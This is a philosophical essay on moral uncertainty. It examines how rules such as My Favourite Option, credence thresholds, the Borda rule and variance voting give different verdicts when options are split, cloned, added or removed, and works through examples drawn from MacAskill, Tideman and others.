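# How the description and division of options changes what is permissible under moral uncertainty

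## Moral uncertainty, options and permissible sets

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts of a situation. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on dinner at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows all this, she may not know whether she must donate the money or may spend it on dinner, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she could not find that out by reading more about malaria.

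Philosophers disagree about whether doubts like Alice's affect what she ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes externalism, the view that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about ordinary facts, whatever she believes about morality. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have each defended a version of it. MacAskill and colleagues reply with another dinner example. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one of these hypotheses and worse on neither, so there seems to be something wrong with ordering the foie gras, even if animal welfare in fact has no moral value. Anyone who accepts this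 accepts that moral credences can affect what an agent should do.

### The parts of a decision

MacAskill and colleagues require an agent's options to be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that she will carry out exactly one of them. They otherwise leave the notion open, allowing options to be acts or plans. MacAskill's earlier article, *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), defines an option as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true at the time of choice. A menu is the list of options from which she chooses.

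Propositions can be more or less detailed. Alice can make it true that she gives the £20 to the malaria charity, and she can also make it true that she gives it by card. Giving by card is a more specific way of giving, which we can call a version of giving. A menu that contains "give" cannot also contain "give by card", because the two overlap. But a menu can contain "give by card" and "give in cash" instead of "give", and the definition does not favour the shorter menu over the longer one.

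The agent also has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several moral theories. A theory can be a whole system, such as a particular form of utilitarianism, or a single contested claim, such as that killing is no worse than letting die. Each theory assesses the options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Within one theory, MacAskill and colleagues mostly treat an option as permissible when no other available option is more choiceworthy. An agent who is unsure which theory is correct also needs a way to get from several assessments to one decision.

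### What is best and what is permissible

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, separate the question of what would be morally best, given an agent's uncertainty, from the question of which options she may legitimately choose. Many moral theories answer these questions differently even for an agent with no moral doubts. On such theories, giving away half one's income may be best without being required. Someone who thinks that only the best option is ever permissible can still recognize that the two questions are distinct. Permissibility here is relative to the agent's moral beliefs, so an option can be permissible in this sense but impermissible in fact, and the agent may even be sure that it is impermissible in fact.

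MacAskill and colleagues do not answer either question in quite these words. They rank options by "appropriateness", where one option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent, with the same options and beliefs, would prefer it. An option is appropriate without qualification when no alternative is more appropriate. They say in a footnote that they are not discussing permissibility under moral uncertainty, and they allow elsewhere that appropriateness and permissibility may differ. For example, an agent might be certain of a theory on which two options are both permissible but there is more reason to choose one of them. If she may choose only what is appropriate, she may not choose the other option, although she is certain that morality permits it.

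Some rules for moral uncertainty directly produce a permissible set, meaning the options that the rule allows. Others rank options by appropriateness, and a ranking does not yield permissions without a further step. Without another cut-off, the natural step is to count only the top-ranked options as permissible, which tends to make generous acts obligatory.

### Rules that count permissions

An aggregation rule takes the menu, the theories' assessments and the agent's credences, and returns a ranking or a permissible set. The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, on which an option is permissible if the theory in which the agent has most credence permits it.

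Following one's favourite theory raises a problem similar to the one with options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has credence 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory and 0.6 in utilitarianism, and must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so she should kill. She then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and divides her 0.6 equally between them. Counting the two forms separately makes non-consequentialism her favourite at 0.4, so she should not kill, even though both forms of utilitarianism give the same verdict in this case.

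Adding up credences across theories avoids this. Let P(A) be the total credence of the theories that permit option A. In Sophie's case, P(kill) is 0.6 however finely she divides utilitarianism. Several rules use only P(A).

- My Favourite Option selects whatever has the highest P(A), the option most likely to be right.
- The every-theory rule permits A only if every theory with credence above zero permits it, so that P(A) is 1.
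- The any-theory rule permits A if at least one such theory does, so that P(A) is above 0.
- The credence-threshold rule permits A if P(A) reaches some fixed level, say 0.8.

Versions of these rules are old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, which is close to the every-theory rule. Jesuits held, among other things, that one may act if the principle permitting the action is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. If there are only two principles, this is a credence threshold of one half.

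Barry and Tomlin discuss a related modern rule, which they construct from a principle in Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). It sorts options into the certainly permissible, the possibly permissible and the certainly impermissible, and requires the agent to choose from the first of these classes that contains an option. In effect, the agent applies the every-theory rule if any option satisfies it, and otherwise applies the any-theory rule.

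They think this rule is far too strict. Suppose Sue, who is comfortably off, receives $30,000. She is 99% confident that she may do as she likes with it. She gives the remaining 1% to a view based on Peter Singer's, on which she must give it all away, though she thinks keeping it would be only a minor wrong even if that view is correct. The rule requires her to give everything away, because that is the only option certain to be permissible. The every-theory rule on its own also requires this, and both rules would still do so if her credence in Singer's view were one in a million. A credence threshold of 0.99 or less would let Sue keep the money, but the choice of threshold would need a justification.

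A different case counts against every rule on the list. Ten people are drowning, and Sue has equal credence in a consequentialist theory and in a theory that gives great weight to not harming people. Barry and Tomlin score an option at 0 under a theory that permits it, and further below 0 the more wrong it is under that theory.

| Option | Consequentialist theory | Non-consequentialist theory | Average |
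|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one bystander, save ten | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Mildly harm one bystander, save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Leave the bystander alone, save nobody | −20 | 0 | −10 |

They judge that Sue should choose the mild harm, which seems right, even though both theories forbid it. Its P is therefore 0, so no rule that uses only P can select it when another option's P is above 0. P reflects only whether theories permit an option, but Sue also needs to know how wrong each option would be.

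### Choiceworthiness and its scales

The last column of the table shows the obvious remedy, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses an option with the highest total. Decision theorists ordinarily treat uncertainty about facts this way, and MacAskill and colleagues defend the method as the default for moral uncertainty too. On the top-ranked reading, the permissible set contains every option with the highest total.

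Averaging requires information about the distances between options, which many moral theories do not provide. Ordinal theories only rank options, so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 1,000 do, and an average of such numbers is meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues find it plausible that Kant's ethics is ordinal. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

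On an interval-scale theory, the gaps in choiceworthiness between options have relative sizes. Suppose a utilitarian theory treats saving one person for certain as just as choiceworthy as a 50% chance of saving two. Then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. The theory's numbers still have no fixed zero or unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant, then adding the same constant to each, gives another set that represents the theory equally well.

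That freedom causes problems only when we compare theories, because a −20 on one theory is as bad as a −20 on another only if their units match. Barry and Tomlin assume that the units match in their case. MacAskill and colleagues show that finding something on which two theories agree may not be enough to match their units. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years, and a drug gives someone nine more years. For a person aged 16, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16, or 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a person aged 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. (The book rounds the gain to 0.5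 and gets 18.) On both theories, saving two people of the same age is worth twice as much as saving one, but the exchange rate between the theories' units depends on that age.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this rules out all comparison between theories. Edward Gracely concluded in the 1990s that weighing rival theories against each other is meaningless, and that one should act on the most likely one. MacAskill and colleagues think only some theories can be compared, and look for a method that works when they can't be.

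### Theories as voters

They find it in the theory of elections. An electoral system has to combine many people's preferences without a way to compare how strongly different voters feel, and often with only each voter's ranking of the candidates. An agent with ordinal, incomparable theories is in the same position. We can treat each theory as a voter, each option as a candidate, and the agent's credence in a theory as the weight of its vote. Some familiar worries about elections then disappear. Theories can't misreport their preferences to get a better result, as voters can, and an agent who misstated a theory's ranking would only deceive herself.

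They choose the Borda rule from the available voting systems. An option's score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results. The option with the highest total is the most appropriate. For interval-scale theories that are not comparable with one another, they propose variance voting, a variant of expected choiceworthiness that first rescales the theories so that their choiceworthiness numbers have the same variance.

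One of their cases shows how far the rules differ. Julia, a judge, is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, with a much smaller risk of a riot. Her credences and the theories' rankings are as follows:

- utilitarianism, 0.35: convict, then retrial, then acquit
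- common-sense morality, 0.34: retrial, then acquit, then convict
- a deontological theory, 0.31: acquit, then retrial, then convict

Taking each theory to permit only its top-ranked option, the permissible sets come out like this.

| Rule | Permissible set |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | convict |
| My Favourite Option | convict |
| Every-theory | empty |
| Any-theory | convict, retrial, acquit |
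| Credence threshold of 0.34 | convict, retrial |
| Credence threshold of 0.5 | empty |
| Expected choiceworthiness | undefined, since the theories give only rankings |
| Borda | retrial |

The Borda totals are 0.68 for the retrial, −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction. MacAskill and colleagues think this is the right answer because Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best, which they think should outweigh a one-percentage-point difference in the chance of being best. The empty sets are a separate problem, because an agent who may choose only from an empty permissible set cannot permissibly even decline to act, since declining is itself an option.

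The Borda rule does not recover everything that a ranking leaves out. In the drowning case, with equal credence in two theories that rank the three options in opposite orders, it gives every option a score of 0, so mildly harming the bystander is no better than killing him. MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties as the ordinal counterpart of being neutral about risk. Rankings alone may not support anything more. But an option's score depends on how many options rank above and below it, and therefore on which options are on the menu.

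### Three ways to change a menu

Alice's menu is "eat out" and "give". There are three things that can happen to it.

Splitting replaces an option with two or more versions that together exhaust it. For example, "give" becomes "give by card" and "give in cash". This changes only the description of Alice's options, since she can make the same propositions true as before.

Merging reverses this by replacing the two versions with the single option "give". Again, this does not change what she can do. But if a theory evaluates the two versions differently, merging can hide that difference.

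Adding or removing an option changes what an agent can do, or at least what she believes she can do. For example, she gains an option when a friend offers to match a donation and loses one when a restaurant closes.

It is hard to tell from a menu alone whether an option has been split or a new one added. Suppose Alice's menu is now "eat out", "give by card" and "give in cash". She could have split "give" into two, or she could have started with only "eat out" and "give by card" and then found a £20 note in her coat. Only in the second case has she gained an option. But the menu, her credences and the theories' assessments are the same in both cases, so a rule that takes only these as inputs must return the same permissible set. Such a rule therefore cannot ignore every split and also respond to every addition.

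Theories, unlike options, also come with credences, so when Sophie divides utilitarianism in two, the halves can share its weight. Options have no weights to share, so the rules above count two versions of giving as two entries on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related complaint about My Favourite Option, that its verdicts depend on how one individuates options, just as the verdicts of My Favourite Theory depend on how one individuates theories.

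If Alice may eat out when her list of options has two entries but not when it has three, something should explain the difference. A new way of helping the children might explain it, but a second way of paying for the same nets presumably does not. For any rule of this kind, including one meant to keep a superintelligence within the morally permissible, we should therefore ask which changes to the list should make a moral difference and which changes the rule allows to make one.

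## How splitting an option changes the verdict

Elections have a familiar version of this problem. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12. A girl named Michelle was also running, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle got 12 and Charlotte got 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

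This is vote-splitting, in which an option loses support because its supporters divide among similar options. It happens under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) gives a case with higher stakes, the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. Together, the two Republicans had about 61% of these votes. The totals don't include second choices, so we can't tell from them whether either Republican would have beaten Martin if the other hadn't run.

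### Clones

In his paper, Tideman looks for a voting rule that would have defeated his trick. He calls two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone does not change whether a given outsider wins or whether some clone wins, though it may change which clone wins.

Several options can be permissible at once, so we need a version of this condition for rules that can return several winners. Delemazure (2026) gives one in *Independence of Approximate Clones*. Suppose x and y are clones and we remove x. Then every option other than x and y must be permissible if and only if it was before, and y must be permissible if and only if at least one of x and y was.

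The definition of clones mentions only rankings, so very different options can satisfy it. Tideman, however, thinks voters see clones as very close together, and *Cloning in Elections* (2014) also takes the definition to reflect similarity. In Julia's case, acquitting Smith and ordering a retrial are clones because utilitarianism ranks conviction above both, and the other two theories rank it below both.

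In her case, My Favourite Option selects conviction (0.35) because the theories that oppose conviction are split between a retrial (0.34) and acquittal (0.31). If acquittal were not an option, a retrial would have 0.65 and would win. MacAskill and colleagues attribute the verdict to the rule's disregard for second-best options. We could equally attribute it to vote-splitting, with acquittal in Charlotte's role.

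Delemazure notes that exact agreement of this kind is unlikely in an election with many voters, since some will have unusual preferences. But if an agent had three theories that each ranked three options at random, any given pair of options would be clones 8 times in 27. So clones in this sense should be common under moral uncertainty, and many of them won't be two versions of the same act.

### Who gains from a clone

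Vote-splitting hurts the option that has the clone, so Berker and colleagues call plurality voting "clone-negative". They call the Borda rule "clone-positive" because a candidate can benefit from having a clone under that rule.

We can see why by computing Borda scores from head-to-head comparisons. Let X's margin over Y be the credence in theories that rank X above Y, minus the credence in theories that rank Y above X. X's Borda score is the sum of its margins over all the other options, so each option can raise or lower the others' scores.

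Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours A and 0.4 in a theory that favours B. Under the Borda rule, A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.2. Now suppose she gains a third option, a slightly worse version of B that both theories rank immediately below B. B's margin over the new option is 1, so B's score rises to 0.8. A's margin over it is only 0.2, so A's score rises to 0.4. B now wins, although she still has more credence in the theory that favours A and neither theory ranks the new option first. Tideman pointed out in 1987 that a candidate does relatively better under the Borda rule when the ballot includes another candidate whom every voter ranks immediately below.

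A clone can also change the result between two other options. Tideman gives an example with 48 voters and five candidates, v, w, x, y and z, in which v and w are clones. Candidate y wins with a Borda score of 14, and x scores −4. If w drops out, x wins with 14 and y falls to 0. Neither v nor w is ever close to winning, but w beats x by 18 votes and loses to y by 14, so including w takes 18 points from x and gives 14 to y.

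### Two ways to flick a switch

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a moral case of this kind, which they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie. Sophie is watching a runaway train head towards five people working on the track. She can do nothing. She can flick a switch that sends the train onto another track, where it will kill one person. Or she can push a large man in front of the train, which will kill him and stop it. Her credences are as follows:

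- utilitarianism, 40%: switch, then push, then do nothing
- simple Kantianism, 30%: do nothing, then switch and push equally
- sophisticated Kantianism, 30%: do nothing, then switch, then push

Doing nothing beats flicking the switch by 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, and beats pushing by the same margin. Flicking the switch beats pushing by 70 points, because two theories with a total credence of 70% prefer it and simple Kantianism is indifferent.

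| Option | Margin over doing nothing | Margin over switch | Margin over push | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Flick the switch | −20 | – | 70 | 50 |
| Push the man | −20 | −70 | – | −90 |

Sophie should therefore flick the switch. But suppose she can flick it to the left or to the right, and every theory regards the two as equally good. She now has four options. Doing nothing has a margin of 20 over each flick and 20 over pushing, so it scores 60. Each flick still scores 50, because its margin over the other flick is zero. Pushing scores −160. Sophie should now do nothing and let five people die, even though the only change is that flicking the switch has been split into two equally good options.

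The two flicks aren't strictly clones under Tideman's definition, because simple Kantianism ranks another option, pushing, as equal to them. But every theory ranks both flicks the same way against each of the other options. We can call options clones whenever this is true, and exact clones when every theory also ranks them as equal to each other.

MacAskill and colleagues find the result bizarre and respond by giving each option a size, which the two flicks would share. Without sizes, the effect grows with the number of flicks. With n flicks, doing nothing scores 20(n + 1), while each flick still scores 50. If the lever had 100 positions, doing nothing would score 2,020.

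Dividing an option does not always count against it, and finer descriptions do not always favour inaction. Suppose there is one way to flick the switch but k ways to push the man, such as with the left hand forward or the right. Doing nothing then scores 20(k + 1) and flicking the switch scores 70k − 20. With two ways to push, flicking the switch leads by 120 to 60. With 100 ways, it leads by 6,980 to 2,020.

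We can put these results together. Let there be m equally good ways to do nothing, n to flick the switch and k to push the man. The scores are then:

- each way of doing nothing: 20n + 20k
- each way of flicking the switch: 70k − 20m
- each way of pushing: −20m − 70n

Flicking beats doing nothing when 5k is greater than 2(m + n). In the original case, 5k is 5 and 2(m + n) is 4, so flicking wins, but one extra entry for either flicking or doing nothing reverses the verdict.

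| Ways of doing nothing | Ways to flick | Ways to push | Do nothing | Flick | Push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 | −90 | flick |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 50 | −160 | do nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 30 | −110 | do nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 120 | −90 | flick |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 120 | −160 | flick |

Adding an exact clone of an option leaves that option's score unchanged, raises the scores of options that beat it head to head, and lowers the scores of options that lose to it. On Sophie's credences, doing nothing beats flicking the switch by 60 to 40, so adding a second way to flick the switch counts that advantage twice. Adding a second way to do nothing also helps doing nothing, because it lowers the score for flicking the switch by another 20 points. Pushing loses more heavily to flicking the switch than to doing nothing, so adding ways to push favours flicking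 the switch. Comparing the second and last rows shows that, once there are two ways to flick the switch, dividing the push changes the verdict from doing nothing to flicking the switch, although pushing comes last in both cases.

Exact clones can't do this on a menu that starts with only two options. If B has a positive margin over A, every copy of B keeps that positive score, while A's score falls with each added copy.

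The effect also depends on whether the versions are exactly equal. Suppose Sophie can flick the switch silently or while insulting the man on the side track, and every theory ranks the insulting flick below the silent one. Suppose also that the two theories that prefer the switch to pushing prefer even the insulting flick to pushing, while simple Kantianism ranks the insulting flick below pushing. The silent flick now scores 150, against 60 for doing nothing. Flicking the switch lost under the Borda rule when the two ways of doing it were equally good, but it wins easily when one is slightly worse. Berker and colleagues' label "clone-positive" therefore fits only the case with unequal versions. Their paper assumes that voters never rank candidates as equal, and in Oddie's case the tie between the versions puts flicking at a disadvantage.

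### Splits and variance voting

The Borda rule uses only the rankings of options, while variance voting also uses the distances between them. MacAskill and colleagues show that variance voting still depends on how we divide the options. In their example, two theories assign choiceworthiness as follows.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

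Each theory's numbers have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so variance voting can use them without rescaling. If we divide D into two equally good versions, the variance rises to 59.2 for Theory 1 and 66.2 for Theory 2. To equalise the variances again, we have to shrink the differences between Theory 2's numbers relative to those between Theory 1's, so Theory 2 has less influence than before.

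The book gives no credences for this case, but splitting D changes the verdict if we assign 0.39 to Theory 1 and 0.61 to Theory 2. Before the split, D scores 13.42 and A scores 13.12, so D wins. After the split, we have to shrink Theory 2's numbers by about 5.5%, so each version of D scores 12.69 and A wins with 12.79.

D loses because it is further from the average on Theory 2, which favours it, than on Theory 1, which opposes it. A second copy of D therefore adds more to the spread of Theory 2's numbers than to the spread of Theory 1's. This reversal occurs only when the credence in Theory 1 is between about 0.387 and 0.4. Even then, nothing of moral interest has changed, because the versions of D are exactly equal on both theories.

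When theories share a common scale, expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem. An option's score then depends only on its own choiceworthiness and the agent's credences, and adding an exact clone changes neither.

### Exact ties and small differences

Adding exact clones doesn't change the verdicts of the rules that count permissions either. In Oddie's case, both Kantian theories permit only doing nothing, so doing nothing has a total credence P of 0.6. Utilitarianism permits flicking the switch. If there are two equally good ways to flick it, utilitarianism permits both, and each has a P of 0.4, the same as the single flick had. Under My Favourite Option, Sophie should therefore do nothing, however many equally good ways there are to flick the switch.

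This may seem odd, since My Favourite Option looks like plurality voting and plurality voting is the standard example of vote-splitting. The difference is that a plurality voter has to name one candidate, while a theory can permit several options at once. A closer comparison is approval voting, where voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. Tideman observes that approval voting copes well with what he calls "perfect clones", candidates whom every voter regards as equal. Anyone who approves of one would approve of them all, so their number makes no difference to whether they are among the winners. (It can matter when someone breaks a tie by lot. If Alice may either eat out or give, and picks from her permissible set at random, splitting "give" into two equal versions raises the chance that she gives from 1/2 to 2/3.)

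But Tideman also shows that ordinary clones can cause trouble under approval voting. If Michelle's and Charlotte's supporters had each approved only of their first choice, he would still have become treasurer. Moral theories that permit only their top-ranked options are like these voters. If such a theory ranks one version of an act very slightly above another, it no longer permits the lower-ranked version.

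Suppose Alice has credence 0.4 in a theory on which eating out is best, and 0.3 in each of two theories on which giving is best. If her only options are giving and eating out, P(give) is 0.6 and P(eat out) is 0.4. She then notices she can give openly or anonymously. One of the theories that favour giving ranks anonymous giving slightly higher because it is humbler. The other ranks open giving slightly higher because friends might follow her example. Both still rank either way of giving above eating out, and the theory that favours eating out is indifferent between the two ways of giving. Each way of giving now has a P of 0.3. The table compares this split with one in which all three theories rank the two ways of giving equally.

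| Rule | Before the split | Two equal ways of giving | Two near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | eat out | eat out | eat out |
| My Favourite Option | give | both ways of giving | eat out |
| Any-theory | eat out, give | all three | all three |
| Credence threshold of 0.4 | eat out, give | all three | eat out |
| Credence threshold of 0.5 | give | both ways of giving | empty |
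| Borda | give | both ways of giving | both ways of giving |

Under My Favourite Option, the split changes the verdict from giving to eating out. With a threshold of one half, it leaves Alice with no permissible option. In each case, the agent's total credence that giving beats eating out is still 0.6.

This split does not change the Borda rule's verdict. The disagreement between the two theories cancels out, so each way of giving scores 0.2 and eating out scores −0.4. Neither kind of rule is safer in every case. Exact clones can change the Borda rule's verdict but not the verdicts of permission-counting rules, while near-duplicates can seriously distort the verdict of My Favourite Option in a case where the Borda rule's verdict stays the same.

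Dividing an option can distort the results of the permission-counting rules more when more theories share the credence. If a single theory held the whole 0.6, its favourite way of giving would keep all of it. If each theory prefers a different version, two equally probable theories can reduce the largest share to 0.3, and six can reduce it to 0.1. This qualifies the earlier point that adding up credences makes it harmless to divide a theory. Sophie can harmlessly count two forms of utilitarianism separately while both permit the same options. If she also divides the options, the two forms may permit different ones, which would split their combined 0.6.

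The every-theory rule is even more sensitive to splitting. Suppose that in Alice's case every theory with credence above zero instead ranks giving above eating out. P(give) is then 1, and the rule permits only giving. Now suppose we split giving into open and anonymous giving. Theories with a total credence of 0.99 rank anonymous giving slightly higher, and one theory with credence 0.01 ranks open giving slightly higher. P is then 0.99 for anonymous giving, 0.01 for open giving and 0 for eating out. The rule therefore permits nothing, even though every theory ranks both ways of giving above eating out.

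If all of them ranked the two ways of giving equally, both would have a P of 1 and the rule would permit both. The rule based on Lockhart's principle would also avoid the empty set, because it would fall back on the any-theory rule and permit both.

The any-theory rule and My Favourite Theory satisfy Delemazure's condition in full. If a theory's top-ranked option is one of two clones and we remove it, the other clone moves to the top of that theory's ranking, so the theory permits the same options outside the pair as before. This is enough for both rules, because the any-theory rule permits the top-ranked options of every theory and My Favourite Theory uses the ranking of just one. Both rules have other problems, since the any-theory rule permits almost anything to an agent with varied enough credences, and the verdict of My Favourite Theory depends on how she counts theories.

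### How small and how common

The size of the difference between the two ways of giving doesn't matter. Suppose that Alice's theories do share a scale, and that each assigns 10 to the option it ranks highest. The two theories that favour giving assign 9.9 to the version they rank lower, and all other values are 0. Splitting giving lowers its expected choiceworthiness from 6 to 5.97, which is still well above the 4 for eating out. But P falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and it would fall just as far if the lower-ranked version were worth 9.999. A theory either permits an option or doesn't, so even the smallest difference in choiceworthiness can remove all of a theory's support for an option.

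For the same reason, knowing how close two options are to being clones isn't enough to tell whether splitting changes the verdict. Delemazure measures this closeness by the share of voters who don't rank the two candidates next to each other, and by the average number of candidates whom voters place between them. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberation experiments and figure-skating competitions, he finds that the closer two candidates are to being clones, the less likely it is that removing one changes the winner. But both measures are zero for Alice's two ways of giving, since no theory puts eating out between them. They are perfect clones in Delemazure's sense, though not in Tideman's, and My Favourite Option still changes its verdict. Its verdict depends on whether the theories that favour giving agree on which way of giving is better.

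Exact ties are probably rare on some theories. If flicking the switch to the left takes slightly longer, and the delay makes the five very slightly more likely to die, utilitarianism ranks flicking it to the right higher. But simple Kantianism ranks even pushing the man and flicking the switch as equal. An agent with most of her credence in theories that compare expected outcomes should therefore expect near-duplicates rather than exact ties when she describes her options more finely. Whether these near-duplicates cause a problem depends on whether her theories disagree about which version is better, as they did about Alice's two ways of giving.

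This result also depends on the assumption that a theory permits only what it ranks highest, which many moral theories reject. A theory that slightly prefers anonymous giving might well permit open giving too. If both of the theories that favour giving permitted both ways of giving, each way would keep its 0.6 and the split would not change the verdict.

Even a lenient theory has a cut-off, and two versions of an act can fall on opposite sides of it. But for open and anonymous giving to both lose support, one theory would have to exclude only open giving and the other only anonymous giving. That seems much less likely than two theories disagreeing about which is better.

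## How adding or removing an option changes the verdict

Unlike splitting an option, adding or removing one changes what an agent can do, and sometimes that should affect which of her other options are permissible. But a rule's verdict on those other options can also change when the added or removed option seems irrelevant to the choice between them.

MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager at a large sales company who must hire one of three applicants. Applicant A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. Applicant B is a recent graduate from a privileged background, with a strong CV. Applicant C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason is unsure whether compassion, qualifications or benefit to society should decide the matter, and his credences are as follows:

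- a form of virtue theory, 30%: A, then B, then C
- a form of non-consequentialism, 30%: B, then C, then A
- a form of consequentialism, 40%: C, then A, then B

| Applicant | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| B | −40 | – | 20 | −20 |
| C | 40 | −20 | – | 20 |

Under the Borda rule, Jason should hire applicant C, which MacAskill and colleagues think is intuitively right. Each applicant comes first in one ranking, second in another and last in the third, so Jason should follow the ranking in which he has the most credence.

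Suppose A is no longer available. B beats C by 60 to 40, so Jason should hire B. Jason was not going to hire A anyway, and no theory's ranking of B and C has changed. But A's presence had added 40 points to C's score and taken 40 from B's, which outweighed B's lead of 20 over C.

### Four conditions with one name

Economists and philosophers often say that a rule like this violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but they use that name for at least four different conditions.

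Kenneth Arrow's condition requires that when several people's rankings are combined into one, the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow proved that no method can satisfy this and four other plausible axioms when there are at least two people and three options. List notes in *Social Choice Theory* that the Borda rule violates this condition. In Jason's case, for example, suppose we keep all three applicants but move A from second place to last in the consequentialist ranking. B now scores 60 and C scores 20, so B overtakes C, although every theory ranks B and C as before.

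John Nash's condition, from his theory of bargaining, applies when some of the agreements available to two parties are ruled out. If the original solution is still available, and the parties would get the same as before if talks failed, it must remain the solution. The economist Amartya Sen's property alpha applies the same idea to choice in general. Both conditions concern removing options while everyone's rankings stay the same, unlike Arrow's, which concerns changes in how people rank a fixed set of options.

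A rule can therefore satisfy one kind of condition without the other. If we scored Jason's applicants against every conceivable applicant, not just those on the menu, removing A would not affect the verdict on the others, but changing the theories' evaluations of A still could.

R. Duncan Luce's independence condition requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and choosing y to be the same on every menu that contains both. Suppose Alice is equally likely to eat out or to give by card. She then learns that she can also give in cash, and is as likely to do that as to give by card. To keep the ratios fixed, each option must have a probability of 1/3, so adding a duplicate way of giving lowers the chance that she eats out from 1/2 to 1/3.

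### Smaller and larger menus

For rules that return a permissible set, we need three conditions.

- Contraction consistency, which is Sen's property alpha: if an option is permissible on a menu, it is also permissible on any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion consistency, Sen's property gamma: if an option is permissible on each of two menus, it is permissible on the two combined.
- The outcast condition: deleting options that were not permissible leaves the permissible set exactly as it was.

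If a rule satisfies both contraction and expansion consistency, an option is permissible on a menu exactly when it would be permissible against each of the other options alone. Contraction consistency implies that an option permissible on the whole menu is also permissible in each of these pairs, and expansion consistency implies the converse.

MacAskill and colleagues use the name "Contraction Consistency" for the outcast condition, which requires that removing impermissible options not change which options are permissible. A different condition requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed. The two are equivalent for a rule that always permits exactly one option, but otherwise a rule can satisfy either without the other. The Borda rule violates both in Jason's case, because removing A, which is impermissible, makes C impermissible too.

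Other rules share the Borda rule's problem. Jason's credences are an instance of what List calls Condorcet's paradox, in which C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. Suppose a rule permits only the option favoured by the greater credence when there are two options. Any applicant it permits from the full list becomes impermissible when the only other applicant left is the one who beats them. The rule therefore violates contraction consistency unless it permits nobody from the full list. A credence threshold of one half avoids the violation by permitting nobody, because no applicant has a P above 0.4. To permit somebody and also satisfy the outcast condition, a rule that decides pairs by the greater credence would have to permit all three.

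### Money pumps and tactical voting

MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this objection is. They consider two reasons for wanting a rule to satisfy the condition and find neither compelling.

One reason is the fear of a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. Suppose Jason has provisionally chosen A, and an agency charges a small fee whenever he changes his mind. On all three theories, lower fees are better, but who gets the job matters more. C beats A, so Jason pays to switch to C. B beats C, so he pays to switch to B. A beats B, so he pays to switch back to A, and has now paid three fees to end up with his original choice. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that money-pump arguments work, and cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclical preferences need not be vulnerable to money pumps.

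Their reply works here if Jason can foresee the offers. He knows that if he switches to B, he will then switch back to A. So once he has chosen C, his real alternative is A with three fees, and C beats that by 70 to 30. He therefore pays one fee, hires C and stops.

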